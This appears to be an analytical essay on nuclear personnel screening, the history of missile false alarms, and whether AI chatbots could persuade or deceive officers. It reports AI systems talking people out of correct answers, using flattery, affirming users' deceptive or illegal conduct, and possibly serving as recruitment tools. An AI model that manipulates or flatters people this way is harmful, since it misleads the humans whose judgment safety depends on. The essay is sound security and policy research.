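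The National Research Council accepted part of this argument. It advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a bad result should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. But it pointed out that polygraph screening lacks the more accurate second test that medicine usually has. A commander who interviewed a persuadable but loyal officer would have the same difficulty, because there would be no misconduct to confirm or rule out.

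A follow-up could resemble the approach the Defense Science Board preferred, in which trained teams assess troubling behavior and help people before they become violent. The Board thought such teams could be small. The Navy's central unit had three full-time agents, two part-time analysts and a psychologist, supported by 70 trained field agents who did this work alongside other duties. But these teams respond to something a person has said or done, which gives them more to discuss than a questionnaire score would.

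Training is a more promising response. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a program that teaches people how a language model works by having them play the part of a model being trained. The program reduced participants' overall odds of being persuaded by an AI. They showed signs of resisting manipulative attempts while viewing ethical recommendations more favorably. The benefit did not depend on how much participants said they knew about AI, which fits the finding by Yazan and colleagues that self-rated knowledge offered no protection.

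But if a short course helps people in general, a force could give it to all 10,000 and skip the test. The course would then also reach the two people the test missed, and nobody would have a label in their file. Selecting people makes sense only when the response, such as several hours with a psychologist, is too expensive to offer to everyone. Training also has limits, since it did not stop David Slater.

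Labeling an officer "easily manipulated" could do harm even if the label officially had no consequences. Officers already hide medical problems for fear of suspension, and a commander who knew about the label might pass an officer over for a sensitive post. The National Research Council warned that false alarms can damage morale and drive good people away, and that confidence in a weak test may lead an agency to relax its other precautions. It did think polygraphs could deter some spying and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. A susceptibility test would have little of this value because being persuadable, unlike spying, is not simply a choice.

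### A trait or a moment

All of this assumes that susceptibility is a fairly stable property of a person, like height. The experiments better support the view that it depends heavily on circumstances. In the work by Jones and colleagues, a difference of one standard deviation on the questionnaire corresponded to a difference of about 4 points, whereas telling students that a consistently wrong adviser had been wrong lowered its success by 27 points.

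People were also easier to persuade when they were less confident in the particular answer. The researchers estimated that an AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. The same student could therefore be easy to persuade about one question and hard to persuade about the next.

The persuader's behavior may matter too. Of the tactics the researchers examined, flattery was most strongly linked to success, including when it came in the adviser's first message. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Flattery was not essential either, because GPT-5 used it much less often than the older model and still persuaded most people.

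Timing is harder to study in a laboratory, but some of the espionage cases followed personal upheavals, which suggests that it matters. An officer tested in a good year might have scored as resistant and then become much easier to influence after her marriage ended. A yearly test could detect some of this change, but a crewmate would probably notice the divorce sooner.

None of this rules out a general trait. Short questionnaires and single conversations are noisy measures, and noise makes real differences between people look smaller than they are. To find out whether the trait exists, researchers would need to test whether the same people give way repeatedly, to different persuaders and on different subjects.

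*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could answer part of this question. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. The researchers measured their personality, need for cognition and trust in AI before each conversation, and participants rated afterward how much their opinions had changed. The data can show whether people whose opinions shifted in the first week tended to shift again in the fourth. But each participant discussed the same subject with the same model every time, so someone who was repeatedly persuaded might be persuadable in general, or only about one subject, such as climate change, or only by that model. The 770 were also the most persistent of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who dropped out may have included many who disliked being argued with.

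## What one warning officer, analyst or communicator can change

An officer who is easy to persuade is dangerous only to the extent that others act on what she does or reports. Influencing her would not necessarily cause a launch, and in most jobs it could not. A warning officer might dismiss a real alarm or vouch for a false one. An analyst might leave a doubt out of an assessment. A communicator such as Captain Pell, the invented command-post officer, might delay a message. Any of these could change what a leader believes, or when he learns it, in a crisis where he has only minutes to decide.

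### From sensor to leader

After a series of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), an unusually full public account of how a warning moves through the American system. The equipment it describes is now long out of date, but the report shows where people are involved in the process.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1980 the data went to four command posts. Two belonged to NORAD, the American and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command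 center and its backup.

When the data looked doubtful, officers at these posts held a conference. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, 1979 to mid-1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | 0 |

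Only 147 of the 3,850 display conferences concerned a possible threat to North America. The rest were routine, so duty officers had plenty of practice with harmless signals. NORAD's commander decided whether to escalate a doubtful signal.

People also shape the warning after the sensor data arrives. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Dumbacher (2025) explains that American officials would try to verify an attack with secret and public sources, including foreign news and social media. Officers, civil servants and political appointees would then choose what to pass upward and how to present it.

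### Stanislav Petrov

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles. A panel in his bunker was flashing "LAUNCH," and the computer had rated the warning highly reliable. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. Neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launches. He was not certain, but he called his commanders and reported a false alarm.

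Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that sunlight reflecting off high clouds over a Montana missile base triggered the satellite's sensors. They write that Petrov "took no action," which is hard to reconcile with the account that he called his commanders. In both versions, his superiors did not get the confirmation that would have made the alarm more believable. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he thought they wanted to blame him for faults in equipment that had entered service too soon.

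Sources disagree more about how much depended on Petrov. Dumbacher writes that the world escaped a possible Soviet counterattack only because Petrov judged the alarm to be false. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the alarm went up the chain automatically, so higher command centers would have assessed it too. If they had also believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig thinks the leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

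Chatham House, a London policy institute, takes the middle position that Petrov's report may have prevented the preliminary command. This seems the most reasonable reading. Podvig's argument draws on how the Soviet system worked, while the popular story assumes that Soviet leaders were ready to launch on a satellite warning alone. But the leaders were frightened that autumn, only weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people, and nobody can be sure how they would have behaved.

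### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet attack. According to a posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would command American forces in a nuclear war, without him on board.

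The missiles came from a simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. By its account, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced, so it is unclear whether any one person caused the alarm.

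According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the military canceled the alert because the satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack.

Robert Gates, a former member of the White House security staff, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call that night from his military assistant, William Odom, who woke him with news of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. If this account is accurate, Brzezinski's patience kept a false report from the President. But Odom's own notes from the period, made public in 2020, raise doubts about whether he made that call, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

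Seven months later, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD communications computer. The computer constantly sent the other command posts messages giving the number of attacking missiles, normally zero, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. In the early hours of June 3, 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within moments, 200. The staff called NORAD, which had detected no missiles. The duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to start their engines so they could escape if the attack proved real.

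Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts' displays disagreed. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But calling the conference automatically triggered other steps, and as a result an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

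NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned on June 6. It later added a display that showed its staff what they were sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that he should usually compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' errors. Five years later, GAO testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both statements can be true, since many steps separate starting a bomber's engines from sending it to a target. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors might have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

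Defense Secretary Harold Brown also had the opposite worry, writing in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause someone to ignore a real one. An officer who learns from experience that alarms are nearly always false will usually be right to doubt them, but might therefore be slow to believe a real one.

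### Norway and Hawaii

In January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected a rocket rising from Norway, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights, and Russia had received notice of the launch, but nobody passed the notice up the chain of command. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* describes how aides gave President Boris Yeltsin the case used to order a nuclear strike, but he did not believe the attack was real.

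Accounts of the danger vary widely. Russia Matters, a Harvard project on Russia, cites an American expert who wrote that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake," but also notes that Podvig considers the danger seriously exaggerated. According to some American accounts, the Russians recognized the rocket as harmless within minutes. Public accounts do not identify who failed to forward the notice, or why. Officers may not know that a true message is missing, even though they could question a false one that reached them.

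The Hawaii alert of January 13, 2018, came from a public warning system with no connection to nuclear weapons. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recording he played included the word "exercise," but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer, who said he thought the attack was real, sent phones across the islands an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. His colleagues had understood that it was an exercise, but he could send the alert without a second person's approval.

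Within minutes, US Pacific Command confirmed that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. It dismissed the officer, who officials said had confused drills with real events before, and began requiring two people to send an alert. The remaining dispute is over how to divide the blame between him and the way the agency ran the drill.

### Single points of influence

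A single point of influence is a person whose report others act on without a separate way to check it. Warning officers and analysts may be such people because leaders see little for themselves. Leaders get a summary of summaries, and an early error may look more certain at each stage as people drop the qualifications. They may also have no time to ask where a judgment came from. Dumbacher notes that American and Russian forces can launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles, and that an American president can order a launch without consulting anyone.

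In its PRP manual, the Department of Defense addresses a similar danger by giving "critical" status to people who could harm "nodes and equipment that represent near-single-point-failure elements" of the command system. The word "near" suggests that there is usually some backup. The same entry covers people with access to both the codes that authenticate orders and a means of transmitting them.

The counterargument is that many safeguards stand between one person's error and a war. Separate sensors have to agree, officers at several posts confer, and the two-person rule covers the weapons and their controls. A leader then has to decide, and he can refuse to believe the warning, as Yeltsin did. In each of these cases, someone or something contradicted the false warning before anyone used a weapon.

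The history supports this reply when it comes to launches. The individuals caused or prevented smaller events, such as a public panic, an aircraft's takeoff or perhaps a preliminary command. But no false alarm has led to nuclear war, so every known case is one in which the safeguards worked or luck helped. The errors were also accidental. Nobody had designed the 1980 data to be convincing, and officers recognized it as false partly because it made no sense.

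### Disloyal and deceived officers

A disloyal warning officer who wanted to mislead her superiors would have to lie. Colleagues with the same data might contradict her, and she would need to invent reasons if they questioned her. An officer who has been deceived would pass any loyalty test and can defend her judgment sincerely, which may make it more persuasive.

A deceived officer's sincerity also makes her error easier to correct. The Hawaii officer had no reason to hide why he sent the alert, and a colleague could have stopped him with one sentence a minute earlier. A disloyal officer would have ignored the colleague. Deception is therefore most dangerous when an officer has to act alone or when the people around her believe the same thing.

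It can also be hard to tell a planted doubt from good judgment. Petrov distrusted a new computer system, and he was right. If someone had persuaded him beforehand that the satellites were worthless, he might have made the same report of a false alarm during a real attack. His superiors could have told the two reports apart only by checking his reasons against other evidence, such as the radars.

### When several people believe the same falsehood

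Adding people to a decision helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three officers review a false warning, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of believing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all three believe it is 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that in 1 case out of 100, the same false information has already convinced all three. If *c* is the chance of such a shared error, *p* is each officer's own chance of being wrong, and *n* is the number of officers, the chance that everyone is fooled is:

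*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is 11 times the risk with independent officers. A fourth officer exposed to the same information would lower the risk only to about 1.0%. An independent radar would help far more, because persuasion can't change its readings.

During the 1979 false alarm, several command posts saw the same convincing attack because the same simulated data had reached all of them, so their agreement did not confirm it. In the 1980 false alarms, a faulty chip put twos at random into the missile counts, and the posts saw different things, which helped to expose the error. Both times, the sensors provided independent evidence that there was no attack.

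In correlated deception, one falsehood misleads several people who are supposed to check one another. It would be the human version of the 1979 false alarm, and it could happen if colleagues had read the same false story or relied on the same adviser. This is a bigger problem for judging an adversary's intentions than for detecting missiles, because no sensor measures intentions. Analysts have to compare sources and argue with one another, and they need to know whether three reports come from three sources or one.

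Besides adding reviewers, organizations can protect the independence of the people who assess warnings. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those responsible for responding. None of the officials they asked disagreed, though nobody had formally studied the question.

### AI-made falsehoods

Dumbacher worries that a deepfake, a convincing fake video, image or recording, could make an American leader mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. She cites a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to put down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin seemed to declare a full mobilization. Both circulated in public, and she does not claim that either entered a warning system. A fake video could make an ambiguous signal look more threatening to the people interpreting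 it, though it cannot make a missile appear on radar.

More recent fakes have come closer to decision-makers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how someone used a fake of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from his counterparts. It also describes AI-generated falsehoods that spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and helped spread them.

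A falsehood that reaches a leader on his own phone bypasses warning officers and analysts. A skeptical officer is then a safeguard only if the leader listens to her. Dumbacher fears that a leader might trust what he has seen himself over an intelligence assessment.

Many fakes together can do harm even if none is convincing. In an essay quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Herb Lin warns that AI could overload analysts with disinformation and leave less time for decisions. In the Arms Control Association's article on AI and nuclear command, the retired general Jack Shanahan says adversaries could tailor disinformation to the indicators that warning staff watch, or to the military's internal communications. These are forecasts by experienced people, and the public record contains no case of an AI-made falsehood causing a nuclear alert.

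### AI inside the warning system

AI inside nuclear command systems could also introduce errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists, states that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. Shanahan wrote three months later that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The report and Shanahan may be using "AI" in different senses, since a program that follows fixed rules is much more predictable than one that learns patterns from data.

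Messmer thinks that AI could reduce the danger by recognizing patterns faster and giving leaders more time. But a learning system needs examples, and there is very little data from real nuclear crises. Its errors could also be hard to catch because operators may not be able to see how it reached a conclusion. Workshop participants discussed evidence that people often trust a machine's output over a human's, even when they have visible reasons not to. If several command posts relied on the same model, its mistakes could reach all of them at once, as the simulated attack did in 1979.

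Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, apart from simple tasks such as switching on backup power. She wants human operators to keep reporting incoming missiles, and intelligence agencies to tell policymakers when AI has altered or produced information. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, already labels machine-generated reports. She also suggests a required period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a launch decision. She argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack.

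That proposal would give a deceived officer's colleagues time to find her mistake, but new weapons may make it harder to carry out. According to AI Frontiers, the time to verify an attack and choose a response has traditionally been 15 to 30 minutes, but maneuvering hypersonic missiles could cut it to less than ten. The threat assessment conference of June 3, 1980, did not end until 32 minutes after the first false missiles appeared.

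## Whether screening would notice an officer changed by an AI

If colleagues may have only minutes to catch a misled officer's mistake, it would be much safer for someone to notice the change in her beforehand. The argument that screening might fail to do this has four premises:

1. Screeners look mainly for past misconduct and visible impairment.
2. A person who changes slowly may show neither.
3. Conversation with an AI can bring about such a change.
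4. One changed person can do serious harm.

If all four are true, nuclear forces cannot rely on screening to prevent that harm. Screening might still catch most such officers, and an AI might rarely change an officer in the first place.

Suppose that Captain Pell, the invented command-post officer, talks to a chatbot on her own phone every evening for a year.

### What commanders and crewmates would see

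Defenders of the PRP can object that it looks beyond past misconduct. Under the Department of the Air Force's manual, Pell's certifying official must observe her on a "frequent and consistent" basis. If her duties made that impossible, he would have to submit a plan for gaining the same confidence by other means, such as extra interviews, credit checks or a call to a former supervisor. He must also remove her if he loses confidence in her reliability, even if she has broken no rule.

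The objection is partly right, because a commander can act on things that no list of suitability factors covers. But if Pell kept doing her job well, her commander might have no reasons to put in writing.

A second objection is that people who are groomed or radicalized often change visibly. Friends and relatives of lone terrorists usually knew about their extreme views, though observers reported marked changes in far fewer spies. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, notes that after several espionage cases co-workers said they had noticed unusual behavior but did not know how to report it, or to whom. Screening therefore missed some changes that other people saw. Signs that nobody reports don't help a commander, but that problem is easier to fix than a change with no signs.

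Heavy chatbot use may have visible effects of its own. HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship* describes a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which longer or heavier use was associated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less socializing in some people. Pell's crewmates might see her withdraw. They would probably suspect a breakup first, but her commander could talk to her or send her to a clinician without knowing the cause.

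Psychosis would be easier to notice. *Manipulating minds*, a RAND report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examines whether anyone could use AI-induced delusions as a weapon. The researchers found 49 documented cases of AI-induced psychosis, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. Most involved people with earlier mental health conditions, and HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that the researchers thought near-term effects on key security roles unlikely. The PRP is well suited to catching this, since its founders worried about psychotic servicemen. The RAND researchers were more concerned about targeted manipulation, whose victims might show no symptoms.

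### What the newer checks cover

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018, replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) retired the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. GAO cites the council's statement that all national security personnel are enrolled in continuous vetting. The system includes an FBI service that reports arrests in real time (ClearanceJobs, *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population*). Other automated checks cover financial and public records.

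These checks are much faster than the old ones. Under the old system, if the police had arrested Pell a month after a reinvestigation, security officials might not have learned of it for years unless she or her commander told them. But someone has to judge each alert. DCSA's open investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in a single quarter of 2026, partly because of follow-up work on alerts, and the council rated the government's progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, after contractors complained, the agency was gathering information on how it resolves alerts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how often an alert leads to anything useful.

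A year of conversations with a chatbot would not by itself change Pell's arrest record or credit report. The old reinvestigations for Top Secret clearances included interviews, in which she or an acquaintance might have mentioned the conversations. Losing those interviews probably matters little, given how poorly reinvestigations did at finding spies, but it leaves her unit with more of the responsibility for noticing a change in her.

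The duty to report contacts comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. ODNI explains that people with access to classified information must report any continuing association with "known foreign nationals" that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, as well as contact that involves exchanging personal information. The rule applies to relationships online as well as in person. They must also report anyone's attempt to draw classified information out of them, by whatever means.

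Pell would therefore have to report a Ukrainian boyfriend she had met only online, even if he later turned out to be software. A chatbot she knows to be a chatbot is not a foreign national, wherever its owner is based. If it started asking about her codes, the natural rule to apply would be the duty to report attempts at elicitation. But the directive has no category for a correspondent who changes her opinions without ever asking for a secret.

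SEAD 3 also requires people to report colleagues for heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, unwillingness to follow rules, and anything else that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. That last category could cover a troubling change of loyalty, but it would be hard to apply to a crewmate who had merely become certain that an adversary was bluffing.

The government monitors its own computers more closely. A 2012 White House policy requires agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks, but nobody was checking what was printed during Jack Teixeira's night shift. Monitoring can reveal that an analyst opened files she did not need, so it is useful against leaks and spying, but it reveals much less about what she has come to believe.

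More of an officer's conversations with AI will now take place on official systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to…* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok to a platform that already offered Google's Gemini. If the department keeps records of these conversations, investigators could search them after a mistake to find everyone who received the same false answer. Manipulation would be harder to spot while it is happening, because a persuasive conversation need not contain obvious appeals to fear or guilt.

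### How far an AI could change her, and what would follow

One objection to the premise about AI is that its measured effects on people are modest and mostly fade. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn Pell against her service if she started out loyal to it.

This is less reassuring if Pell already leans in some direction. HSToday cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 major AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal conduct. Such a chatbot might never give Pell a new grievance, but it could keep telling her that the one she has is justified. The persuasion experiments were not designed to measure this.

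Some intelligence veterans expect such attachments to be used deliberately. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA and now works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, predicts that companion apps will eventually collect personal data for recruitment and influence. No public case has confirmed this prediction yet.

The two-person rule, coded locks and independent sensors make it very unlikely that Pell could cause a launch. The objection therefore holds if "serious harm" means only a nuclear war started by one officer, but not if it includes smaller disasters, such as Christopher Cooke's leak of missile secrets or a wrong assessment in a crisis.

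The objections work very differently against recruitment, radicalization and deception.

**Recruitment.** Most of the defenders' arguments are strong here. A recruited Pell has to do something forbidden, such as copying a file or hiding a contact, which polygraph examiners, network monitors and financial checks can detect. The lack of evidence that an AI can complete a recruitment also supports the defenders. Screening remains unreliable against recruitment, since existing checks missed Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes for years, but AI adds less to that old problem than to the others.

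For radicalization, the strength of the objections depends on whether the officer talks to people. Most extremists in the research did, but that research predates modern chatbots, and Jaswant Singh Chail confided mainly in his AI companion. If people try out their ideas on chatbots instead, their friends may hear less, though nobody has measured whether this is happening. A better defense is that persuasion effects fade, but they might not fade for someone who returns to the same conversation every night.

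**Deception.** Only the objection about procedures succeeds, because a radar or a colleague with other sources can still contradict a deceived Pell. She has no misconduct to confess and cannot report a manipulation she has not recognized. Modest average effects are not very reassuring, because one false belief at the wrong moment may be enough. The four-premise argument is therefore strongest for deception, where personnel screening was never the main safeguard.

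### Rules on private chatbot use

The 2023 Scientific American article on "chatbot honeypots" noted that no counterintelligence guidelines existed specifically for users of chatbot apps. The government has since issued several rules on AI, but they mostly concern information and equipment.

A notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or otherwise not approved to hold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the Defense Department's use of AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for some research and security work. The same law orders the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems. These rules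 forbid Pell to paste a message format into a public chatbot and keep certain models off her office computer. They do not address what a chatbot she uses at home might persuade her to do.

No published federal rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to require cleared staff to report an AI companion, or to limit private chatbot use that involves no government information or equipment. Individual agencies may have internal rules. John Berry, a lawyer who represents clearance holders, writes in ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) that clients in intelligence agency cases already face questions about their use of AI. He thinks having a companion is not disqualifying in itself, but that excessive reliance on one could raise doubts about a person's judgment, reliability or susceptibility to manipulation. Without a published standard, an officer cannot know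 how much reliance is excessive.

China has instead regulated the companies that provide AI companions. FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) describes rules that gave providers until July 15, 2026, to curb features that foster emotional dependence, and that required large services to undergo security assessments. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companions. The rules apply inside China, so the same companies may still sell different products to Americans.

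FDD, a Washington research institute, does not want the United States to copy these rules. It proposes that the Federal Trade Commission share what it learns about companion apps with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which could judge whether a foreign power might exploit the apps. This would place no burden on officers. But FDD distinguishes sharply between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people also use for company.

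### Remedies and what they would cost

The simplest proposal would extend SEAD 3's reporting rules to cover relationships with AI. If Pell had to report her chatbot, a security officer could tell her who owned it and what it did with her data, and her commander would know to ask how she was. But the government would first have to decide when using a chatbot becomes a relationship. The PRP had roughly 10,600 people in 2016. If a third of them had used AI for company or emotional support, the same share as in the month-long British experiment, a broad rule would have produced about 3,500 reports, nearly all about harmless use.

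Those reports would also be unusually intimate, because people tell chatbots about their marriages, their health and their fears. Many officers would not file them, and having already broken the rule would give them a new reason to stay silent if a conversation later became worrying. It would make more sense to require officers to report only an AI, or a correspondent they cannot identify, that asks about their work, urges them to keep the contact secret or presses them to act against their orders. This rule would miss an AI that only made arguments, but it would give security staff far fewer reports to read and honest officers much less to fear.

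The Defense Department is preparing "very basic" but required AI training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026). The 2026 defense law also adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training. GAO had earlier found that nine of ten defense organizations did not consistently train staff about the risks of publicly available digital information, and that eight had not assessed threats in every required area, which included insider threats.

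David Slater's case suggests that a lecture is unlikely to be enough. The experiments in which feedback helped students resist a bad adviser point to a better design. Officers could commit to a judgment, discuss it with an AI that might be misleading them, and then see the correct answer.

The exercise would have to include advisers that were right several times before they misled anyone, because feedback can also build misplaced trust. It would take hours from crews who already train constantly. Instructors should check that officers still accept good advice afterward, since a warning officer who had learned to doubt everything might dismiss a real attack.

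Easier access to counseling may make officers less dependent on software by giving them a person to confide in, and a counselor could help an officer without establishing whether anyone had manipulated her. But officers fear suspension if they ask for help. Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA includes directive for DOD to prioritize use of AI* (2025) reports that a congressional committee ordered a briefing on suicide prevention, including efforts to reduce stigma. The committee also urged the Air Force to develop AI tools that identify people at risk early. Such tools could reach some people sooner, but if a warning from one led to suspension, officers would have another reason to hide their troubles.

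The PRP already has a model for more confidential help. A victim of sexual assault may choose a restricted report, and the clinician can then tell the commander that the person should be suspended from nuclear duty without revealing why. The Pentagon could extend this to counseling for loneliness, doubts about the mission or dependence on a chatbot. Commanders would lose potentially useful information, and a counselor could misjudge someone who was dangerous. An officer could still be suspended, but her colleagues would not learn the reason from her file.

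INSA, an association of American intelligence agencies and contractors, describes AI tools that flag changes in the tone of a person's messages, changes in what they access and drops in their productivity. It recommends tailoring the response to the person, such as giving security training to an employee who was manipulated without knowing it, and warns employers not to treat every disengaged employee as a threat. On government networks, such tools add to monitoring that people already expect.

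Extending them to private phones would be much harder to justify. It would cover conversations that no other check reaches, but it would also expose messages from spouses, children and friends who never agreed to it. With so few true cases among thousands of loyal people, nearly every alarm would be false. A falsely accused officer's chances of clearing herself would depend partly on her service. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy allow a written rebuttal when a commander moves to decertify someone, and the Navy also allows an appeal, but the Air Force allows only asking a higher authority to reconsider. Officers who knew that software was reading their messages might also stop confiding in the people most likely to talk them out of a bad idea.

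Anyone may be misled, so a commander can require a second opinion on every important judgment without suspecting the person who made it. This protects against manipulation by an AI or a human spy, and against honest mistakes. Because the rule applies to everyone, nobody has to reveal her private life or be labelled a risk. It is also the only one of these remedies that works when the officer doesn't know anything is wrong.

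The second opinion has to be independent, which will be harder when 3 million people use the same few chatbots. An intelligence agency could have analysts record where an AI assistant contributed to an assessment, then have a colleague answer the same question from the original sources without the assistant. The 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for testing the AI models it uses, and that framework could include tests of whether a model's answers lead experts to abandon correct judgments.

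Duplicating work takes time and skilled staff, so agencies could do this only for the most important judgments. An analyst who has several weeks to assess an adversary's intentions can usually wait for a colleague to duplicate the work, but a warning officer with only a few minutes has to depend on independent sensors.
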